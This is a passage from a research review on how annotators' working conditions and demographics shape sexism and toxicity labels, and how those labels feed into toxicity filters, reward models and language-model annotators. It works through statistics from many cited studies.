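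Numbness and distress could push sexism labels in opposite directions. An annotator who has seen thousands of degrading images might no longer notice that a comment treats a woman as an object. Another, after a morning of reading rape threats, might see hostility in a harmless joke. A third might label a patronising compliment "not sexist" because it seems mild compared with the threats. These effects could cancel out, leaving the overall share of comments labelled sexist the same but changing which comments get the label.

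BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs on Women's Unpaid Care and Cognitive Labour* (2026) describes how the promise of flexible, remote work draws young people and educated women into low-paid data jobs. It adds that the growth of generative AI since 2022 has often increased workers' exposure to violent material.

According to a November 2026 report in the Hindi newspaper Dainik Bhaskar, 70,000 people in India check material showing the sexual abuse of children, and they earn 20,000 rupees a month. One woman who does this work had been told that she was keeping children safe, and she asks why doing so has to harm her mental health.

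These reports add evidence that the work harms moderators, but not that it changes their labels. Distress may also affect the labeling of child abuse images, which are usually clearly forbidden, less than the labeling of an ambiguous joke about women.

The support companies offer may not prevent such effects. The moderators in Hyderabad said their wellness coaches did little except move them to less sensitive material until they felt better. A break from the worst material might still improve accuracy, but the moderators' accounts don't include a comparison of decisions before and after one.

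### Experiments on pay

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) tested how pay and instructions affect labelling. They asked 307 people to label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or not accessible to wheelchair users. They randomly gave each person detailed rules, incomplete rules or a single vague sentence. Some people could earn a £3 bonus on top of the £4.50 base payment if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

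| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vague instruction | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus | 78.2% |
| Bonus | 80.1% |

The bonus led people to spend an average of 3.14 seconds on each photograph instead of 2.47, but it raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. When Laux and colleagues looked at each set of instructions separately, the improvement was statistically significant only for people with detailed rules, who reached 86.7% accuracy with the bonus. Extra effort probably helps less when people don't know what the organiser wants.

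The experiment's design partly explains the advantage of detailed rules. One of the researchers set the correct answers by applying those rules, so people given the vague instruction lost points for breaking rules they had never seen. For example, they might have accepted a ramp without a handrail. The same would happen if a project asked people for their own idea of sexism, then marked them against the EDOS definition.

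The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if a company raised low wages. The bonus rewarded accuracy, and the task took less than five minutes, so people had little time to get tired and weren't relying on the job to pay their rent. It's unclear how well paid they felt, because the paper reports a base payment of £4.50 for the task, but the bonus group's instructions described this as an hourly rate.

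An accuracy bonus would be harder to use for sexism labels because it requires a correct answer. On a contested comment, that would normally be the organiser's or the majority's answer, so annotators would earn more by predicting other people's opinions than by giving their own.

Higher pay may also fail to improve labels if workers are still paid by the task. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 73.0% of workers said that bonuses increased their effort, and 49.3% said the same of higher regular pay. But one worker warned that extremely high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. Huang and colleagues recommend paying about $15 an hour, but not much more. This advice is based on workers' accounts of their own behaviour, and some of it applies only where workers compete for a limited number of tasks.

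### Experiments on fatigue and repeated exposure

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a long project in which three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, measured with a version of kappa that ignores how common each label is.

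Two of the students also showed weak signs of fatigue. Their average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 to 1.9 as the project went on, which could mean that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. But if the tweets had appeared in random order, the final mix of labels would have produced an average run of about 1.6 by chance.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when they all labelled it within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Working faster didn't explain the fall in agreement. The typical time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the students sped up most while agreement was still stable.

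Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the longer delays with coursework deadlines, which may have left the students tired or distracted. Or the students may sometimes have worked side by side and discussed the tweets, although they were supposed to work independently. That would explain why they agreed almost perfectly on tweets they labelled within a minute of each other. Agreement at short delays would then be artificially high, and the figures for longer delays would be closer to the students' real differences.

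Most of the annotators' disagreements, early and late, were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. If fatigue does make that distinction harder, it might also make it harder to tell subtle sexism from harmless comments. A tired annotator would probably still notice a slur but might miss a backhanded compliment.

Labels don't always drift, however. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged the writing style of research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. One gave the same label both times on 61 repeats, and the other on 67. The first changed an answer to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, so there was no sign of growing irritation or tolerance. The second labelled more items "annoying" in a later batch, but the rate stayed flat within each batch. A change between days could reflect mood or what the annotator had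 learned in the meantime, rather than tiredness.

Order can affect labels even in a short task. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, the experiment described earlier, each person labelled no more than 50 tweets, but the results varied between versions of the task. One version showed all the labels on one screen, and others asked about hate speech and offensive language separately, in different orders. A change in labels during a session could therefore come from the task's design as well as from fatigue.

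The repeated comments in *What Majority Labels Hide* give limited evidence on how much sexism labels shift. Annotators changed 6.6% of their earlier answers to these comments. Even if every change had been from "sexist" to "not sexist", the share of "sexist" answers would have fallen by only 6.6 percentage points. Changes in both directions would have made the overall shift smaller.

That result limits how much these annotators can have drifted, but harsher work could still have an effect. They labelled ordinary YouTube comments in sessions of about 60. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes data workers who go through 1,000 cases in a shift and sometimes work up to 20 hours a day. None of these experiments comes close to such conditions, which would be unethical to create for research.

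### A framework for testing raters' state of mind

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to test whether strain changes the preference labels raters give when comparing chatbot answers. They use "rater state" to mean a person's current emotions, attention and self-control, as opposed to lasting characteristics such as gender or political beliefs.

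They start with a simple model. Let *p*₀ be the chance that an unaffected rater prefers the first of two answers, *f* the share of labels that raters give while under strain, and *δ* the amount by which strain changes that chance. The share of all labels that favour the first answer is then:

observed share = *p*₀ + *f* × *δ*

If raters under strain give 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the first answer, that answer's overall share rises by 3 percentage points (0.20 × 0.15), for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove this increase. If strain pushed different raters in different directions, the changes would tend to cancel out.

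Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the answers of people in the same group. The effective number of independent raters is 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48. A company could therefore have thousands of labels and still be unable to tell a small shift from chance.

These numbers are illustrations. The paper doesn't measure any effect of strain, and it isn't about sexism. Its main prediction is that distressed raters prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and validation. The most direct test would check whether that preference grows as a rater sees more disturbing content, but companies keep the necessary records private. Outside researchers could look for indirect signs, such as labels that change during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. If labels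 stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis would be weaker.

A sexism project could adapt the idea without exposing anyone to extra abuse. Each annotator would label the same set of comments in a different random order, so that some would read the borderline cases after many threats and others after many harmless remarks. If people who had just read threats were less likely to call the delicate-flowers comment sexist, that would be evidence that exposure affects the labels. Comparing the labels given to borderline comments near the start and end of each session could then show how much of the difference was due to tiredness.

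### Safeguards in sexism labelling

Some academic projects already try to reduce strain and confusion. For their dataset of Spanish-language videos, De Grazia and colleagues had annotators practise on 50 items and then discuss them. An expert on online sexism led the meetings, so annotators had someone to ask about ambiguous cases. The woman who asked OpenAI about the Robin story apparently didn't get that kind of help.

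Small batches are another option. In *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), a study of messages that stir up fear of Muslims in Indian WhatsApp groups, annotators began with batches of 100 messages and moved to 500 once they had more experience. The researchers gave them plenty of time, advised them to take regular breaks, and met with them to check that the work wasn't affecting them. They also pointed out some of the errors in each batch before the next one began, which could make the labels more accurate.

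Many projects warn annotators and let them leave. For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, workers read that the comments could cause mental or physical stress and that they could withdraw at any time. But general warnings may not be enough for everyone. When Huang and colleagues asked workers which safeguard they most wanted in a sensitive survey, 43.4% chose a general warning and 30.9% chose one that named the type of content, such as homophobia.

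A right to refuse is also hard to evaluate if nobody uses it. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators could skip a news article and its comments for personal reasons, but none did. They may have coped well with the material or worried that skipping would make them look unreliable. A worker who loses pay for each skipped item would be even less free to refuse.

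These projects introduced safeguards to protect people, and they didn't compare labels made with and without them. Some safeguards could change the labels by changing who stays. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 23.7% of workers said that offensive content makes them decide not to complete a task. If the people most upset by sexism leave a project, the remaining annotators may be more tolerant of it, and the share of comments labelled sexist could fall. Annotators should still be free to leave, but an organiser who records when they do and, with their permission, keeps their earlier labels can check whether the people who stayed judged the same comments differently.

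## How the labels reach language models

A label affects a chatbot only if a developer uses it, either directly or to train another model. Publishing a dataset of sexist comments doesn't make it chatbot training data. The classifiers trained on EDOS and GERMS-AT, for example, only sort comments.

Developers have documented two other routes more fully. They use some labels to train filters, as OpenAI did with the labels it bought from Sama, and others to train reward models.

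### What developers disclose about filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models to find out how developers remove harmful text. Some developers banned words or websites, some kept only text that resembled a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and some used toxicity classifiers. Perspective, the tool that helped select comments for EDOS, was used in training Google's Gemini and Gopher models.

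The path from raters' labels to a language model is clearest for OLMo, an open model. Its developers published the training text, called Dolma, and the toxicity filter they used on it, so anyone can trace the path at least in outline. The filter is a simple classifier trained on the Jigsaw dataset, a collection of labelled comments named after the Google unit behind Perspective.

Most developers reveal much less. The survey lists ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports don't mention filtering out harmful text. Google's report on Gemma refers only to "heuristics and model-based classifiers". Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers had become less open over time. The survey's list of filtering methods has no category for sexism classifiers, so it provides no evidence that datasets such as EDOS helped to train these models.

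Human raters may also influence filters less directly than they used to. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used GPT-4 and a smaller language model to score the safety of text, then refined its filter with 600,000 scored samples.

### How "woman" and "gay" come to look toxic

Toxicity classifiers can give high scores to harmless comments because they contain a word such as "woman" or "gay". Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, traced this problem to the training data. They used Civil Comments, the collection of news-site comments described earlier, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic. For about 405,000 comments, raters had also recorded whether the comment mentioned an identity, such as a gender, religion or sexual orientation:

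| | Toxic | Not toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an identity | 33,833 | 192,401 | 15% |
| Mentions no identity | 12,202 | 166,694 | 7% |

The odds that a comment is toxic are 0.176 (33,833 / 192,401) if it mentions an identity and 0.073 (12,202 / 166,694) if it doesn't. The odds are 2.4 times as high for comments that mention an identity.

Suppose a classifier gives an identity word this full weight. If a harmless comment would otherwise get a 30% chance of toxicity, its odds are 0.43. The identity word raises them to 1.03, or a 51% chance, so a filter with a 50% threshold removes the comment. No rater considered the comment "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" toxic, but a classifier that had learned to associate the word "women" with toxicity could still flag it.

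A good classifier would put most of the weight on the insults. But many abusive comments contain no slur, and the name of the group they attack may be one of the few words they have in common.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons that toxicity labels can become associated with minority groups. Raters may misjudge language they don't know well, such as African-American English. Abusive commenters also target some groups more than others, so those groups' names appear in a large share of abusive comments even if every label is right. Hiring different raters could reduce the misjudgements, but the names would still appear often in abusive comments.

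Reichert and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged comments with identity words two to three times as often as other comments. They tried to fix this by training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, with and without identity words. Some of the added comments came from templates and a program that paraphrased them. These are the false positive rates of their simplest model, before and after:

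| Training comments | Identity mentioned | No identity mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% |
| Rebalanced | 10% | 6% |

Rebalancing narrowed the relative gap in how the classifier treated the two kinds of comment, but it wrongly flagged more of both. A harmless comment about women or gay people would therefore have been more likely to be flagged than before. Half of the new training comments were toxic, compared with about 8% of the original ones, so the classifier was trained as if abuse were far more common.

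These figures combine every identity, including men and Christians, so they don't show how large the effect is for the word "woman" alone.

### Early experiments on filtered language models

In 2021 two research groups tested whether this bias passes from a toxicity classifier to a language model. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but both groups changed the filtering and then measured the effect on the model, which few other studies of labels do.

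Xu and colleagues used four methods to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. All four used training data from Civil Comments. The researchers left out comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic, so the training data lacked many of the contested cases.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A method that uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model's wording as it generates text multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets written in English associated with white Americans, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The researchers' word list for minorities included "lesbian", "gay" and "trans" as well as religious and ethnic groups, but not "woman", so the result provides little evidence about women in general. The two sets of tweets also came from different collections, so they may have differed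 in more than their mentions of minorities.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared how well language models predict text about women and men in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained one model on a large collection of web pages and others on versions of it filtered with Perspective. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. The model trained on unfiltered pages predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with a loss (average prediction error) of 3.414 for women and 3.412 for men. Filtering increased the loss for both, but more for women.

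Human raters confirmed that the filters reduced toxicity. But they judged most of the filtered models' answers that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. Among the answers from the most strictly filtered model that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering further until those scores fell would mostly have taught the model to avoid the subject.

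Welbl and colleagues also show mathematically why a small difference in loss can hide a serious bias. Suppose a filter checks a model's finished answers and lets through a particular text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words) only a fraction *ε* of the time. The filter can then raise the loss per token by no more than:

−ln(*ε*) / *n*

If the filter blocks a 100-token text about an actress 99 times out of 100, users will almost never see it, but the loss will barely change, rising by at most −ln(0.01) / 100 = 0.046.

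### Recent filters and gender

For their 2025 paper, Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on web pages from 2024. They looked for the names of people listed in Wikidata, an online database, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The table shows five of the filters' results for people from Western countries. For people from other backgrounds, the differences between women and men mostly went in the same direction.

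| Filter | Men removed | Women removed |
|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Classifier trained on the Jigsaw dataset | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The classifier trained on the Jigsaw dataset removed women three times as often as men, while Perspective treated them almost equally. Both learned from human toxicity labels, so training on such labels doesn't always produce a large gender gap.

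The gaps also had little effect on how often women appeared in the text that remained. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and, based on the paper's counts, 21.4% after the Jigsaw-trained classifier had run. The Reddit filter, which screens for quality rather than harm, raised their share to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of most of the harm filters they tested but not of the two quality filters.

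A filter could remove sentences about women more often because it makes more mistakes about them, or because those sentences are more likely to contain abuse or pornography. Someone has to read the sentences to find out. For a follow-up reported in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students, a man and a woman, to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged. This included what looks like an ordinary sentence of music history, about a Black woman singing about sex in the early 1970s.

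The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so that percentage isn't an estimate of how often filters are wrong in general. The students also agreed only moderately with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46.

The same study tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's requests or answers for harm. It reports that the automatic systems flagged mentions of women and transgender people too often. These are the results for transgender people:

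| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are high because the researchers calculated them only for sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. This choice could also distort the comparison. One filter was a list of slurs with no terms for transgender people, so a sentence about a transgender person was more likely to have entered the sample through the sexual word list. That alone would raise the figures in the first row, and it could raise the others too because the guardrails tended to flag the same sentences as the sexual word list.

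Nobody labelled individual comments to make the sexual word list, yet it showed one of the largest gaps, so annotators can't have caused all of the biased filtering.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Preference labels take a different route. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the usual way of turning raters' choices between two answers into scores, which developers have used for models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is:

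P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and the chance rises as A's lead grows. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both would change nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a user asks for a toast to a colleague who is retiring. Answer A calls her the prettiest engineer the company ever had, and answer B praises her bridges. Of 100 raters, 60 belong to a group that finds A charming, and all of them choose it. The other 40 find it condescending and choose B. The scores that fit these labels best differ by:

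*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

The reward model ranks A above B for everyone, and its scores don't show that the second group consistently preferred B. It would learn the same gap from 100 unsure raters who each picked A 60% of the time. If the company had recruited 60 raters from the second group and 40 from the first, B would have won by the same margin.

The next stage can make the majority's advantage much larger. Developers train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If *τ* is the strength of the penalty, the best possible solution multiplies the model's original odds of writing A rather than B by:

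e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / *τ*)

If the model originally wrote each toast equally often and *τ* is 1, it will write A 60% of the time, matching the raters. If *τ* is 0.1, the odds of A become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it will write A 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weak penalty can make the model almost always write the toast that a modest majority of raters preferred.

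### Gender differences among people who judge chatbots

The two groups in the invented example have opposite tastes. Recent studies suggest that women and men differ much less, at least on general questions of harm and advice.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests, chosen to be mostly borderline, from 0 to 100. Ratings tended to be lower among men than among women, and lower among people who were more educated or more liberal. But the raters' demographic and psychological characteristics together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% counting interactions between those characteristics. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

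The choice of raters can still matter despite those percentages. Most of the variation was bound to come from the requests, which ranged from harmless to extremely dangerous, but a small, consistent difference between raters could decide the label for a request near the threshold.

A larger study found almost no average difference between women and men. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected about 23,000 choices from 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each of 2,262 short scenarios described a dilemma, such as whether a manager should admit to a frightened team that she is afraid too. Ten people chose the better of two actions, one of which expressed a particular trait. The table shows how often women and men chose that action:

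| Trait | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% | 48% |
| Empathy | 41% | 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 42% | 42% |

Women chose the empathetic action two percentage points less often than men, contrary to the stereotype, but the gap could easily be due to chance. People who gave another gender contributed at most 37 ratings per trait, too few for a useful comparison.

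The averages can't rule out disagreement about particular dilemmas. The researchers designed some scenarios to favour the action that expressed the trait and others to favour its opposite. If women were more likely than men to recommend confronting a boss but less likely to recommend confronting a friend, these differences could cancel out in the average. The toxicity ratings that Goyal and colleagues collected showed a similar pattern. The dilemmas also weren't about sexism, where a gender difference would be most likely.

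Taubenfeld and colleagues put the same dilemmas to 25 language models and told them to recommend one action. Even when people were almost evenly divided, a typical model gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. Training on preference labels could cause this, as in the example of the toast, but the study didn't compare models before and after such training.

### Raters who contradict themselves

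Both the reward model formula and the comparisons between women and men rest on the assumption that raters have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have none. They re-analysed the PluriHarms ratings and PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person in PRISM had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

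In PluriHarms, no one rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared ratings within three pairs of similarly worded requests. People's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. Three pairs is a very small sample, and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues then gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score, which is how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, divided by how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average.

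The details in the paper's appendix suggest that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for about 11% of requests, rather than the 18.6% the paper reports as its main result. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and took the majority label. Compared with drawing from everyone, the label changed for 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Reaching roughly 18.6% requires adding the two counts.

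Even 11% would matter to a developer, but it's unclear whether the change is an improvement. Because the requests within a theme differed in how dangerous they were, a careful rater could get a high inconsistency score by rating a harmless privacy question 5 and a request to stalk someone 95. Raters with high inconsistency scores were also more lenient, so removing them could exclude a point of view as well as careless ratings.

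Ghafouri and colleagues didn't report the changed labels separately for women and men. They did test whether gender predicted inconsistency. Women scored 0.044 higher than men on a scale where 1 means no more consistent than random, but with a standard error of 0.024, the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual level. Gender also seems unlikely to explain why inconsistent raters were more lenient, because women gave higher harm ratings than men in this dataset. The researchers didn't train a reward model, and they call the effect on one an open question.

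### Testing the whole route

To find out whether raters' gender changes a chatbot's behaviour, researchers would have to follow the labels all the way. They can't assign people a gender at random, but they can control whose labels train a model. A convincing experiment would need several parts:

- Large groups of women and men would judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions, including many pairs in which gender matters.
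- The researchers would train separate reward models on the women's labels, the men's labels and labels from randomly mixed groups of the same size. The mixed groups would show how much the models differ for reasons other than gender.
- They would use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, and repeat the training several times because results vary from run to run.
- Women and men who didn't know which model was which would judge the finished models' answers to new requests.

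An experiment on filters could follow the same plan, but also train some models on text with the same number of documents removed at random. This would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of having less text.

Existing studies each cover part of this route. Binns and colleagues studied the link between raters' gender and a toxicity classifier, Welbl and colleagues the link between a classifier and a language model, and Ghafouri and colleagues the link between the choice of raters and the majority label. None of them connected raters' gender to a language model's answers.

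Such an experiment could be expensive. Switching between women's and men's labels made very little difference to the classifiers that Binns and colleagues trained. If the effect on a chatbot were equally small, researchers would need many training runs for each group to distinguish it from chance. Labels about sexism might produce a larger difference, so an experiment that used only labels for general toxicity could miss it.

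## When language models do the labelling

Language models that learned partly from people's labels now produce labels themselves. Some help choose which comments annotators see, as Perspective did for EDOS. Others suggest labels for a person to check, label comments without review, or judge another model's answers. In any of these roles, they can reproduce earlier annotators' idea of sexism in data that looks new.

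### Old norms in new data

*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) describes 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving the influencer Anna Lewandowska. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, labelled each comment as misogyny, gender stereotyping or neutral. An expert chose the final label only when their labels differed.

As a check, an expert also labelled 100 random comments without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.5 gave the same label for 79% of them (a kappa of 0.60) and Grok-4.3 for 73% (0.53). Gajewska considers this agreement enough to confirm that the dataset is reliable. But if both models made the same mistake, the wrong label went into the dataset uncorrected.

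Different language models may well make the same mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama label excerpts from conversations. The two models' labels agreed more with each other (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with the majority labels of five people (0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama).

Gajewska then trained classifiers on the new labels. One scored 0.76, compared with 0.51 when she trained it on a Polish dataset of general abuse. The gap probably shows that misogyny needs its own training data, but GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 had also supplied the test labels wherever they agreed. A classifier trained on their labels therefore had an advantage, because it had learned their labelling patterns.

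A language model can also get a labelling norm from its prompt. In *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas*, Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues (2025) based their prompt on the EXIST guidelines, which assign "yes" both to sexist tweets and to tweets that criticise sexism. A filter trained to remove whatever a model labelled "yes" could therefore learn to remove women's complaints about harassment too.

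Older labels may also fit newer text badly. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026), people checked texts that a sexism classifier had flagged but a toxicity classifier had rated clean. They judged 76.9% of these texts from GPT-2 to be demeaning or stereotyping, but none from GPT-4 and only 8.3% from GPT-5. The samples may have been tiny, since 76.9% is 10 out of 13 and 8.3% is 1 out of 12.

### When people check a model's suggestions

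Schroeder and colleagues also tested whether human review corrects a model's labels. In their experiment, 410 crowd workers tagged the conversation excerpts with themes, such as reasons for getting a Covid vaccine. Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers on each excerpt chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, this rose to between 81% and 87%, whether or not they knew the suggestions came from AI. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

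The model's suggestions made workers more confident but no faster. They also changed the apparent findings. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. If a model rarely suggested "sexist" for patronising compliments, people who reviewed its labels might approve a dataset in which hardly any of those compliments were labelled sexist.

### Current models as annotators of sexism

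*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 300 speeches about women's political rights. A man and a woman had labelled the speeches for hostile and benevolent sexism and settled their disagreements through discussion. The annotators judged 66 speeches sexist, while Claude flagged 39. Its flags were right 77% to 86% of the time, but it found only 43% to 46% of what the annotators had found.

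GPT-5.6 Terra made the opposite kind of mistake on Arabic comments, often flagging religious advice about modesty that local annotators accepted. According to *What Majority Labels Hide*, it matched two of the Moroccan annotators on 83% and 84.5% of test comments, but matched the third, who labelled far fewer comments sexist, on only 73.1%. Replacing all three with this model would have favoured the views of the two who labelled more comments sexist.

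Models can err in opposite directions on the same task. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model labelled 60.4% of harmless tweets as hate speech, while another model, Zephyr, tended to miss hateful ones. Switching models may therefore change how much abuse a dataset seems to contain, much as switching annotators would.

### Mistaking opposition for sexism

In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) examined tweets about female British MPs. Many came from April 2022, when a newspaper reported a claim that Angela Rayner had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract Boris Johnson. People who condemned the story could easily repeat its wording.

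Nine gender studies experts, both women and men, sorted 510 tweets into "sexist", "anti-sexist" and "neither", with three experts judging each tweet. No tweet was labelled "sexist" by one expert and "anti-sexist" by another. Five language models did much worse on the study's tweets. The best scored 53.6 out of 100 on the measure that the EDOS team used. The models called too many tweets sexist and often failed to recognise anti-sexist ones.

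Dutta and Banducci conclude that models confuse resistance with abuse, and that moderation systems could silence people who challenge sexism. This is plausible, but the overall scores don't distinguish anti-sexist tweets labelled sexist from those labelled "neither". The models also made the opposite mistake by applying the anti-sexist label too often.

The voting rule makes the result harder to interpret. When the experts split two to one, Dutta and Banducci kept the minority's label. The rule preserves the judgement of a lone expert who noticed sexism. But if two experts called a tweet sexist and one chose "neither", the final label was "neither", and a model that agreed with the two experts was marked wrong. All five models were small, so current ones may do better.

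### How much annotators' demographics explain

Some developers hope to recover different points of view through persona prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person. This would make most sense if people's demographics strongly influenced their labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) measured that influence on the labels for the EXIST 2024 tweets. Its regression included annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, and gave each tweet and each annotator a separate baseline.

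The paper attributes 92% of the variance in labels to the tweets and says that demographics account for 8%. Its own figures suggest a different division. This type of regression assumes a fixed amount of random noise, π²/3 or about 3.29, which can be added to the variances in the paper:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Individual annotator | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
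| Random noise | 3.29 | 7.7% |

The first three shares add up to 92.3%, matching the paper's figure, so the remaining share of about 8% appears to be noise. This total excludes the influence of demographics, which the regression estimates separately as average differences between groups. The text of the tweet matters most, but individual annotators also differ in ways that their demographics don't explain.

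Gender made no significant difference to whether annotators labelled a tweet sexist, with women's odds of doing so 1.06 times men's. Race and region had much larger estimated effects. Black annotators' odds were 5.5 times those of white annotators, and the odds for people in Africa were 0.06 times those for people in Europe. Many of the Black annotators probably lived in Africa, which would make these two effects hard to separate.

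### Telling a model to judge as a woman or a man

Mohammadi and colleagues then gave four models personas that combined all five characteristics. The table shows how often the models' answers were correct:

| Model | English, no persona | English, persona | Spanish, no persona | Spanish, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 47% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 64% | 64% | 58% |
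| GPT-4o | 76% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 78% | 81% | 80% |

Personas improved only one of the eight results. Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, since the tests used only 326 English and 366 Spanish tweets. The researchers also scored the answers against a single label per tweet, so a persona that perfectly imitated a minority group could have lowered the score.

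Magnossão de Paula and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using 7,958 tweets from EXIST 2023 that three women and three men had each labelled. Women called 45.9% of their tweets sexist and men 45.2%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.237). The researchers told five models, all now old, to judge as a man or a woman, and measured their agreement with each group using Krippendorff's alpha:

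| Model | With women: no persona | With women: female persona | With men: no persona | With men: male persona | With men: female persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.415 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.358 |
| GPT-4 | 0.365 | 0.401 | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.360 |
| GPT-4o | 0.228 | 0.234 | 0.191 | 0.172 | 0.198 |
| Mistral | 0.353 | 0.363 | 0.310 | 0.293 | 0.326 |
| Qwen | 0.378 | 0.372 | 0.345 | 0.347 | 0.337 |

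Telling models to judge as a woman increased agreement with women in three of them and reduced it in two. Telling them to judge as a man increased agreement with men in only two. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral agreed more with men when told to judge as a woman than when told to judge as a man, so the models weren't imitating the two groups.

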